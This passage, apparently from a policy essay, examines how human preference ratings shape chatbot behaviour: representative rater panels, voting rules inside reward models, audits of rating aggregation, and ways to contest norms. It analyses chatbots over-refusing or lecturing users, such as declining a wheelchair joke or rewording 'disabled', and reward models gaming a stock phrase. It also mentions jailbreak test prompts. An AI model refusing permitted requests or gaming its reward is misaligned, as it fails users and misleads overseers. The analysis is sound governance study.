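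Keeping the same people also lets a developer tell real changes of opinion from noise. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written about AI in 2023, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Over the same two years, the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. The 92% probably overstates how stable their opinions were, because people tend to endorse their own words, and 47% edited their text when given the chance.

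Ratings of particular answers are less stable than general principles. In the same study, participants scored their conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. The highest-scoring model also ranked first only 69% of the time. If people are this inconsistent within one session, a developer shouldn't treat every difference between a member's June and August ratings as a change of mind. The developer could repeat a few questions within each session to measure this inconsistency.

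Members who stay can also learn and discuss. In Meta's 2023 forum, opinion on some questions moved by as much as 20.5%. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged each example in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A panel could weigh principles against each other over several meetings. But discussion makes members' mistakes less independent, which weakens the argument that a majority is more reliable than an individual. The simplest solution is for members to rate alone first, then discuss and rate again, and for the developer to publish both results.

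The public could also question a standing panel, unlike the temporary groups that Farrell criticises in Programmable Mutter. The panel could hold a public meeting every six months to explain decisions such as why it allowed the threatening message, even if the members who spoke used codes instead of names.

### How many people, and how many questions

A random sample of $n$ people gives an estimate of public opinion with a margin of error of about

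$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share who give a particular answer. If the developer repeated the lottery many times, the panel's result would fall within this distance of the public's true opinion about 95% of the time. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly:

| Number of people | Margin in percentage points | A group of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 | InstructGPT's raters, if OpenAI had picked them at random |
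| 50 | 13.9 | A tenth of the imaginary panel |
| 100 | 9.8 | Frazier's council |
| 500 | 4.4 | The imaginary panel |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | About as many people as in *Collective Constitutional AI*, again if picked at random |

If 60% of the 500 members would allow the threatening message, most of the public probably would too. But suppose 50 of the members rent their homes, and 60% of those renters would allow it. Support among all renters could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the developer can't tell whether most renters agree. The developer would need 500 renters to bring the margin of error for that group down to 4.4 points. It could expand the panel to 5,000, or recruit extra renters and give each one less weight in the overall result.

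The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected. If one person in ten accepts the invitation, the panel represents people who accept invitations, and adding more of them won't fix that. PRISM's British and American samples still differed somewhat from the census, which shows how hard it is to match a population well.

A fixed panel measures change better than a series of new samples. With two separate samples of 500, opinion would have to shift by about 6.2 points for the developer to be confident that the change wasn't due to chance. If the same 500 people answer twice and 10% of them change their minds, a shift of about 2.8 points is enough. But any bias in the original draw lasts until the members' terms end. A panel with too many landlords, for example, will overrepresent them on every question about tenants.

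Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats a set of ratings as a sample of both people and issues, and proves that the sample has to grow with the complexity of what it is used to choose. Choosing among three constitutions, as Frazier's council would, takes relatively little data. Training a reward model takes much more, because the model could learn a vast number of different scoring patterns, and some of them will fit the panel's answers by accident. Qiu's result also assumes that each rating comes from a separate random draw. If 500 people each answer 100 questions, the developer has fewer than 50,000 independent pieces of evidence.

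PRISM gives a rough idea of how much a panel could rate. Its participants spent 70 minutes on average, including the survey, and gave about 39 ratings an hour. At that pace, 500 people working 48 hours a year would produce around 940,000 ratings. If every member rated every answer, the panel would get through fewer than 1,900 answers a year, or half as many if it spent half its time in discussion. By comparison, InstructGPT's raters ranked at least four answers for each of 33,000 prompts.

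So a panel couldn't replace a whole rater pool without giving up the large number of judgments per answer that makes it representative. It would be better for the panel to decide contested norms and a few hundred test cases, and for ordinary paid raters to apply those decisions to everything else. In Coyne's terms, the panel would have authority, and the paid raters would extend its judgment instead of the company's. The panel's verdicts could then serve as the gold labels.

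Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least for a large developer. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, the ratings and meetings would cost £288,000 a year. Three months of full-time training, on the model of Frazier's council, would add about £6,200 per new member, or roughly £1.6 million a year if half of the panel were replaced annually. Recruitment and staff would cost extra. A small company might struggle to pay this. Many people with jobs or children would also have to turn down a place because of the long training.

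### How a panel could stop representing the public

Serving on a panel can change how people answer, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Members may learn to recognise errors that most users would miss, or start to think like the developer's staff. There is little direct evidence of this in AI ratings, but Meta's 2023 forum suggests how it could happen. About 40% of participants had never used ChatGPT. They were generally more cautious than users where the two groups' opinions differed, and the gap usually narrowed after discussion, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). A panel member chosen to represent people who don't use chatbots may therefore stop resembling them after a few meetings.

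Conditioning is a problem if the developer wants to know what the public thinks, because it spoils the measurement. But if the panel has authority, the public may want its members to learn, just as it wants legislators to. Either way, the developer should put some of the same questions to a new random sample every year. Comparing new members with existing ones is cheaper but less precise. With 125 new members and 375 existing ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

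Dropout could distort the panel in a way that its published composition wouldn't show. Suppose 300 members would allow the threatening message and 200 wouldn't, and the developer keeps overruling the majority. If 100 of the 300 quit, the panel is evenly split. Replacing them with people of the same age, gender and region might not restore the balance, because the members who left shared an opinion that those traits may not predict. The developer should publish how the members who left had voted, as group totals. PRISM's return rate of 35% is a poor guide to how many would leave, because members of a standing panel would have agreed in advance to serve a full term.

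A small panel with real power would also attract lobbying. To overturn a 60–40 decision, a campaign group would have to change the minds of 51 members out of 500, or 11 on a council of 100. Codes make members harder to reach, and rotation keeps a lobbyist's influence from lasting. The company has easier access than any outsider, because it pays the members and may write their training materials. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile those materials. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the money and choose the speakers, including critics of the company.

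The company's control of the agenda is the hardest power to take away. In all of the exercises above that involved Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, the organisers chose the subject, and OpenAI also chose the prompts. Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter that AI companies like to hand over questions they find troublesome and unprofitable, such as how a chatbot should present disputed views, while keeping those that affect their profits, such as who decides when to release a new model. A panel could work in good faith for years on the tone of refusals without learning that the company had told its raters to favour answers that keep people talking.

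*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for judgments about values and acceptable risk, where working slowly is an advantage, and distinguishes these from diagnosing an urgent technical failure. A panel of raters could have a similarly limited remit. For example, it could decide whether a chatbot should ever name a dose without mentioning a doctor, while pharmacists decided which doses were dangerous.

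Within that remit, the members should be able to add questions of their own. If a fifth of them wanted to examine a particular rating instruction, the developer would have to show it to them and let them vote on it, or publish its reasons for refusing. *How to Make AI*, from the advocacy group One Project, goes further and proposes that citizens' assemblies set limits for all AI companies at once, so that no company would lose business by accepting them. Frazier's use of government contracts has a similar purpose.

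## External audit of how ratings are combined

A company could publish its instructions, let a panel vote on contested answers, and still change the outcome when it turned the votes into a training signal. The company does this step internally, after the raters have finished. An external auditor would repeat the step and report how much the company's choices affected the result.

### Sixty raters out of a hundred

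Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula named after two statisticians. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r$ is again the reward model's score, and only the gap between the two scores matters. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, the gap that best fits their choices is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

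Suppose 100 raters compare the menacing message to the landlord (A) with the firm letter (B), and 60 prefer the menacing message. The gap is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The company also tests all the raters against gold labels, which mark the response that does exactly what the user asked as correct. It removes 20 raters who fail, all of whom prefer the letter. Although no rater has changed their mind, 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%, now prefer the menacing message, and the gap grows to ln 3, or about 1.10.

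The larger gap can determine what the chatbot does. Suppose the company adds a separate score for harmlessness, and the letter leads by 0.7 on that score. The letter then wins when all 100 raters are counted, but the menacing message wins when only the remaining 80 are.

A company that uses majority vote would record a win for the menacing message in both cases. This hides the removal of the 20 raters, and it also hides the people who disagreed. The reward model gets the same label as it would if all 100 raters had agreed, and it can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap. With a gap of 2 the loss is 0.13, and with a gap of 4 it is 0.02. Removing raters has no effect on a majority label until the majority changes, and then the label flips completely:

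| Raters included | Votes for A and B | Share for A | Best-fitting gap | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60–40 | 60% | 0.41 | A |
| Without 20 who prefer B | 60–20 | 75% | 1.10 | A |
| Without 20 who prefer A | 40–40 | 50% | 0 | Tie |
| Without 30 who prefer A | 30–40 | 43% | −0.29 | B |

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and criticises the common habit of treating disagreement as noise, through majority votes or statistical filters. In Coyne's terms, this habit suits raters who extend a company's judgment, but not those who provide evidence of what a community thinks.

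### Three voting rules, three winners

A reward model combines people's votes even if nobody designed it as a voting system. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count:

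$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. An answer does well if, on average, many raters prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models will only roughly follow the rule.

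The Borda count is a well-known voting rule, but other well-known rules can produce different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example with 23 voters and three candidates. Suppose the candidates are the menacing message, the firm letter and a flat refusal to help:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Menacing message | Letter | Refusal |
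| 4 | Menacing message | Refusal | Letter |
| 9 | Letter | Refusal | Menacing message |
| 4 | Refusal | Menacing message | Letter |
| 2 | Refusal | Letter | Menacing message |

The Borda count can also work as a points system that gives two points to each rater's favourite answer and one to their middle answer. The refusal wins with 25 points, ahead of the letter with 24 and the menacing message with 20.

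Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes, which here is the refusal. The menacing message then beats the letter by 12 votes to 11.

The ranked pairs rule compares the options two at a time. The menacing message beats the letter 12–11, the letter beats the refusal 13–10, and the refusal beats the menacing message 15–8. Because these results form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest win, and the letter finishes first.

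The result also depends on which answers the company asks raters to compare. If it never shows them the refusal, the menacing message beats the letter. If it includes the refusal, the Borda count puts the letter ahead of the menacing message, even though no rater has changed how they rank those two. Near-copies of one answer can distort a result similarly. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that protects against such copies by changing the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss.

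The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two. Such a rule must make one person a dictator. Developers therefore have to give up at least one condition whenever they choose a training method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that this is true of every method that learns from preferences, including those that train the language model without a reward model.

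Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If two of the nine people who like the letter best falsely rank the refusal last, the refusal falls to 23 points and the letter wins with 24. Ordinary raters rarely know enough about each other's votes to try this, but members of a standing panel who talk to one another might.

### How strongly people feel

Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot on its users' feedback makes it mention the grants less often.

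Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose one point of benefit each from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grants benefits students by 3.2 points on average. But a reward model trained on their choices would score the answer that mentions the grants lower by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always determine the average benefit from comparisons alone. The company would have to ask people how much each answer matters to them, or give some raters more weight. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

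Giving raters different instructions can cause similar problems if the company combines their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

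Next, they used the same ratings to train a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. When they judged answers more cautiously, by the bottom of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, a little over half the ordinary model's rate. Its accuracy at predicting which harmless answers people found helpful was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

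The range of scores could also help an auditor find ratings that followed different standards. In another version of the model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. An auditor who saw a drop like this would have reason to check whether the company had changed its instructions partway through.

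### When everyone agrees and still loses

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward models against two standards from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Pareto optimality requires a reward model to rank one answer above another if every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking. The reward model must then produce that ranking if it can.

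They prove that the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of similar methods can fail both standards when the reward model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature of an answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The counterexample, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains briefly, uses two almost identical answers, one of which every rater prefers. A linear model uses the same weights for all answers. If the weights that best fit the other comparisons favour the worse of the two, ranking this one pair wrongly does very little harm to the model's overall fit.

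This proves that the error can happen but not that it is common. A reward model that could score every answer freely would rank answers by Borda count, so it would place one answer above another whenever every annotator preferred it. Commercial reward models have less freedom than that but more than the model in the proof, since a neural network can learn its own features before it combines them.

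Ge and colleagues also design a rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that violated those standards less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did on both artificial and real preference data. So companies have alternatives, at least for simple reward models, although nobody has shown that these would produce a better chatbot.

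*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* argues more broadly that choosing a voting rule deliberately would probably be fairer, give more accurate answers to factual questions and win wider acceptance. It also points out that a company doesn't always have to pick a single winner. A chatbot could vary its answers to a controversial question, or list a few that together reflect what most people want. This would work better for a question about politics than for the message to the landlord, who will receive only one.

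### Choosing a jury

A company can also state openly whose votes count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for online comments that asks its user to choose the makeup of a jury. A moderator might want six men and six women, divided equally among White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American and Pacific Islander jurors. The software picks raters from the dataset who fit these seats, predicts how toxic each would find a new comment, and averages the predicted scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and takes the median result.

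Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for the experiment. Their juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. The second figure is so large because the original share was tiny, at most about 3%. The new juries changed 14% of the system's decisions about which comments were toxic.

The system predicted individual jurors' scores with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learned only combined scores. It also predicted the combined scores more accurately, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41. Companies therefore don't necessarily lose accuracy by keeping track of who disagrees.

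The jurors never see the comments, however. The software predicts what they would say, so they have no say in the decision themselves. A company could also choose a jury that it expects to agree with it, but it would at least have to write down the jury's composition, and outsiders could object to it. Gordon and colleagues also provide a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. An auditor could use it to identify decisions that depend on one or two seats.

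### A filter that made raters stricter

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. In PRISM, the dataset with ratings from people born in 75 countries, they found someone who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans scored how harmful English prompts were from 0 to 100, they found someone who gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

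For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

The researchers then tested what would happen if a company filtered out inconsistent raters. They had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation within random groups of prompts that the same person had scored. A low ratio meant that the rater scored similar prompts similarly.

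They split the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they simulated small pools by repeatedly drawing five people from the whole pool or from one of the halves. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority's decision on 18.6% of prompts.

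The 18.6% figure needs some caution because the appendix doesn't explain how it was calculated from the reported counts. These are 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The average scores of these two halves differ by 13.19 points, but the abstract says that filtering shifted average scores by over 13 points. If the halves were equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

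More consistent raters judged the prompts to be more harmful, so a filter meant to improve quality would also have made the norm stricter. The direction of this change matters more than its exact size. Age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A company could therefore apply this filter without noticeably changing the demographics it publishes, and outsiders would have no sign that the pool had become stricter.

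The filter might also remove careful people. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how reactors shut down and 95 to a request to disable the shutdown system has a good reason for scores that vary widely within one theme. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model. Keeping everyone isn't obviously better, because random answers would then count as much as considered ones.

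### How an audit would work

Suppose an auditor examines the imaginary medication developer, whose 1,000 raters marked 20,000 chatbot answers as harmful or not harmful, with five raters per answer. The auditor would need:

- every rating, including those the developer discarded, with a persistent pseudonym for the rater, the date and the version of the instructions
- everything the rater saw, including any label that an AI model had suggested
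- the gold labels and each person's answers to them
- a log of every rater or rating that the developer removed or gave a different weight, with the reason
- the code that combined the ratings and the training file it produced
- access to the reward model, at least to submit answers and receive scores

Suggested labels belong on the list because, according to Munir and colleagues, raters are more likely to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. The auditor should also compare the data with recruitment and payment records, because a developer could leave out the raters it had removed.

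The auditor would first run the developer's code on the original ratings. If the result doesn't match the training file, the developer has changed something without documenting it.

The auditor could next restore the discarded ratings, use percentages instead of majority votes, or give different groups equal weight, and count how many labels change. Suppose restoring the discarded ratings changes only 400 of the 20,000 labels, or 2%. If 300 of those labels belong to the 1,600 answers that name a dose, the filter has changed 19% of the labels on the most disputed subject. The auditor should therefore report the results by topic.

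Some labels would change by chance alone. If 60% of the pool considers an answer harmless, a random group of five will produce a majority for "harmful" about 32% of the time. The auditor can estimate this effect by getting more ratings for a sample of answers and repeatedly drawing groups of five from them. The auditor would also need new ratings if the developer had rejected people before they rated any real answers, and could get them by asking a few hundred people who hadn't gone through the screening to rate the sample.

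To measure agreement by group, the auditor would compare the judgments of people who rated the same answers. Each rater in this pool judged about 100 answers, so the 40 people aged 65 or older supplied about 4,000 ratings. If the developer assigned answers at random, roughly 3,700 answers had at least one older rater. Comparing older and younger raters on those answers should be enough to detect a general difference between the groups, but not to explain any single label.

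Simple agreement rates can mislead. If raters mark 90% of answers harmless, two people who answer at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time. The auditor should use a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and look for groups that share opinions as well as groups that share an age or nationality.

The auditor could use the exclusion log to tell whether the developer had removed careless people or dissenters. If eight of the 20 gold labels tested the rule about doses, the auditor could ignore those eight and count how many of the 250 people who failed got at least 10 of the other 12 right. If 150 did, most of those who failed were probably paying attention, and the test had mainly removed people who didn't apply the dose rule.

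Finally, the auditor would check what the reward model had learned. For answers with many ratings, the auditor could compare the model's prediction with the split among raters. It could look for pairs where every rater preferred one answer but the reward model scored the other higher, which is the failure Ge and colleagues describe. It could also add "ask your pharmacist" to 200 answers and measure how much their scores rise. A large increase even for questions about vitamin C would suggest that the reward model had learned to score the phrase highly whether or not the advice was useful.

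Most of this would cost little for a developer that had kept good records. An ordinary laptop could process the whole dataset of 100,000 ratings. Measuring consistency costs more because raters have to judge some answers twice. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, spaced far enough apart that raters don't remember their first judgment.

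### Who could do it, and with what access

Outside researchers can already do part of this work on public datasets. But the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate an answer twice, which is partly why Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms. Public datasets also can't show what a company did with its private ratings. To check that, an auditor would need confidential access to the company's rater records, perhaps on the company's own computers, without learning the raters' names.

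The auditor should choose which models and topics to examine, since a company could otherwise offer its least controversial data. It should also be able to publish its findings without the company's approval. The company could check the report for trade secrets and security risks, but the auditor should say how much it removed at the company's request.

Universities have the necessary skills in statistics and survey research, although many researchers depend on AI companies for money or access. Commercial auditors could handle many companies, but a firm that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and charging companies a fee. The regulator would need people who understand ratings as well as people who understand computer security.

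### Would the new audit laws reach ratings?

In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described that month as the only AI law in the US that requires third-party audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the law requires leading AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and have independent auditors check their compliance. These risks involve mass casualties or major property damage, for example if a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations.

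Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the auditor must assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and report any material deviations. DLA Piper adds that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials and must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules.

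Preference data could count as necessary in a narrow set of cases. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the plans must cover the measures a company uses to reduce catastrophic risks. If a company relied on ratings to teach its model to refuse requests about biological weapons, an auditor could reasonably ask to see those ratings. A request for ratings about landlords, medication or political jokes would be much harder to justify.

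California's new laws deal more with auditors than with what they must examine. CIO Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Senate Bill 813, signed at the same time, sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an early version, says the bill set minimum standards for AI audits under other state laws. Such a registry doesn't require anyone to audit ratings, but it could supply qualified auditors if another law required those audits.

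The registry could also make auditors more accountable. A summary of the bill that CalMatters published before it became law says that registered auditors could not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. The state could investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry. This would give some protection to an employee who discovered that their firm had hidden an unfavourable result to keep a client.

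According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic voluntarily committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. These evaluators might find it easier to examine ratings than auditors who visit once a year. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. They could audit ratings only if their terms of access covered preference data and they had time to examine it.

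For most questions of value, then, an audit would need either a new law or the company's consent. A law could start by requiring companies to keep the original ratings, exclusion logs and code for several years. Without those records, a later auditor would have only the training file and couldn't tell whether a 75% majority was originally 60%.

### What an auditor can't settle

An auditor can't certify that a company combined its ratings correctly, because there is no neutral rule to check against. In the example with 23 raters, the refusal, the menacing message and the letter each win under a respectable rule. The auditor can report whether the company followed the rule it announced, and which norms would change under a different one. The company can fairly easily defend a norm that holds under every rule the auditor tried, such as recommending that users ask a pharmacist about dangerous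 drugs. If the chatbot gives the same advice about vitamin C only because the company removed 250 raters, the company should explain why it removed them.

Auditors also choose which alternative rules to test, and with enough attempts they could probably find one that made almost any company look arbitrary. They should publish their list of rules before seeing the data and explain why each is reasonable for the kind of question the raters answered.

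Even a perfect audit of ratings may not explain what the finished chatbot does. A company can train the same model on other ratings or on AI feedback, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may become less important as companies use more synthetic data and tasks with checkable answers, though they expect people's judgments to remain central to safety training. Auditors should therefore also ask for saved versions of the model from each stage of training. They could ask every version the same few hundred medication questions and see when the chatbot began telling everyone to ask a pharmacist.

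## How affected people could contest rater-derived norms

An auditor decides what to examine and might never look at a norm that bothers a small group. A way to contest norms would let that group demand an answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a rude joke about his wheelchair for his wedding speech. The chatbot declines to joke about disability and offers a line about love overcoming every obstacle. Another user calls herself disabled, and the chatbot changes the word to "differently abled" when it drafts her cover letter. An organisation run by disabled people hears a hundred such stories and suspects that raters marked ordinary talk about disability as harmful.

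*Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a tool for assessing AI risks, notes that most frameworks for responsible AI don't explicitly include a way to challenge decisions. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Alfrink and colleagues, is an exception. It calls for systems "open and responsive to human intervention" from development onwards, with five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also recommends six practices for developers, including third-party oversight and quality checks after release.

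The framework comes from a review of earlier research, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), which builds on it, notes that nobody has validated the framework. It is also designed for people subject to a decision, such as someone whose benefit claim a computer rejects. The wheelchair user has no decision letter to appeal, only one disappointing joke, and he can't tell whether anyone else got the same treatment.

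### The parts of a contest

Anyone affected by a norm should be able to challenge it. Organisations should be able to do so on their behalf, because a single user rarely sees enough answers to notice a pattern. The challenge should name a specific behaviour that the company can check, such as "the chatbot replaces the word 'disabled' when the user didn't ask it to". A general complaint such as "the chatbot is prejudiced against disabled people" is too vague to decide.

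An organisation contesting a norm should have to show that the model behaves as claimed, using a test that others can repeat. It shouldn't have to show where the behaviour came from, since only the company has the ratings. The company could decide first, within say 90 days, and the organisation could then appeal to someone the company doesn't control. Fixing a model may take longer than 90 days, so the decision and the remedy need separate deadlines.

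The decision should come with reasons. *Contestable Camera Cars* mentions earlier work that distinguishes explanations from justifications, and a company could easily offer only an explanation. "Our raters marked these jokes as harmful" explains why the chatbot refused, but it doesn't justify the refusal. Orr's criticism of data summaries suggests that the company may never have recorded a justification. If so, it should have to admit this and decide the question properly.

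### Written principles and the norms raters apply

The norm may not be written down anywhere, though the organisation might assume it is. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows why by studying discretion, the freedom raters have to decide which answer is better when the principles don't settle the matter.

Researchers took 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, such as rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured in each pair of answers from two public datasets. If all the principles that favour an answer favour the same one, raters have no discretion. If principles conflict, or none favours either answer, raters have to choose for themselves. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs.

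For each pair of principles $c$ and $c'$, Buyl and colleagues calculate what they call principle supremacy:

$$PS_{c>c'} = \Pr(\text{the rater sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ conflict})$$

If raters side with rejecting cruelty on 40 of the 50 pairs where it conflicts with protecting free speech, its supremacy over free speech is 0.8. In Anthropic's dataset of harmlessness ratings, raters gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to helpfulness and free speech, though no principle won every time. A rude joke about a wheelchair looks cruel to someone who doesn't know that the user wants it, so raters could produce a norm against such jokes without any instruction about disability.

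Even when all the relevant principles agreed, raters went against them in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14% to 20% in a dataset from Peking University, depending on what they were judging. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a little harsh because the raters had never seen the 21 principles and Anthropic had mostly told them to use their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have mislabelled what a principle favoured. When used as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this largely shows that its choices matched its own earlier labels.

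*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) attributes the same results to raters misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that written principles can differ greatly from the ones enforced in practice. The organisation should therefore challenge what the chatbot does, whatever principles the company publishes. An auditor with access to the ratings could then use principle supremacy to look for the norm. If raters favour rejecting cruelty over free speech 80% of the time overall but 95% in answers about disability, they are treating disability as a special case.

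### Demonstrating the pattern

A hundred stories won't prove that the chatbot treats disability differently, because people rarely report the jokes that worked. The organisation could write 200 pairs of ordinary requests that differ in one detail, such as a rude joke about "my wheelchair" and one about "my old van". It would submit each version five times, because a chatbot's answers vary. Two judges who don't know the purpose of the test would mark each answer that refused, lectured the user or replaced the user's own words. A version would count as softened if at least three of its five answers had one of these faults.

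Suppose the chatbot softens 36 of the disability versions and 6 of the others. It softens only the disability version in 33 pairs, only the other version in 3, and both in 3. If mentioning disability made no difference, a split as lopsided as 33 to 3 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

The organisation should choose the pairs before running the test and publish all of them, including those that don't support its complaint. It should leave out requests where disability is a good reason for a different answer, such as a question about exercise after a spinal injury. It should also record the date and the model version, because the company could otherwise reply that it had already changed the model.

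If raters worked at the same speed and for the same pay as PRISM's participants, judging these 2,000 answers twice would take about 100 hours and cost roughly £1,200. Many charities could afford that but few individuals could, so a company or regulator should run the test itself when an individual brings a plausible complaint.

### Tracing it to ratings

Once the organisation has shown the pattern, the company would look for the cause in its records. Suppose its rating instructions include the sentence "Mark jokes and blunt language about protected groups as harmful." The company takes 400 answers about disability that its raters have already judged and gets new ratings for them, with and without that sentence, from its usual kind of rater and from disabled people. The share of answers that a majority marks harmful might be:

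| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual raters | 62% | 24% |
| Disabled raters | 55% | 9% |

In this invented example, the sentence is the main cause, but the choice of raters also matters. Removing the sentence lowers the share by 38 points for the usual raters and 46 for the disabled raters. Replacing the usual raters with disabled ones lowers it by 7 points if the sentence stays and 15 if it is removed.

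The company would also use an auditor's methods to check how it had combined the original ratings and which raters it had removed for disagreeing with its gold labels.

Even a clear result like this shows only where the labels came from. The chatbot may have picked up its caution elsewhere, and a result from Buyl and colleagues suggests this could easily happen. They ranked the 21 principles by how strongly human raters favoured them, then did the same for models trained on the ratings. On the Anthropic data, two reward models put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the raters. The chatbots trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of the pairs, compared with 69% and 39% before that training. The ratings had shaped the reward models but had no clear effect on the chatbots' priorities.

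This doesn't prove that ratings have little influence on commercial chatbots. The language models were small, and Buyl and colleagues asked them to choose between two answers instead of examining text the models wrote. One model contradicted the principles' consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have had trouble with the format. Still, a company that finds a biased set of labels shouldn't assume it has found the cause. It should also run the 200 pairs on saved versions of the chatbot, as an auditor would.

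### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Future ratings | Existing ratings still follow the old instructions |
| Relabelling | The existing dataset | Users notice nothing until the company trains on it |
| Retraining | The chatbot itself | It takes time and may change other behaviour |
| A written rule | The standard the company publishes | The chatbot may not follow it |

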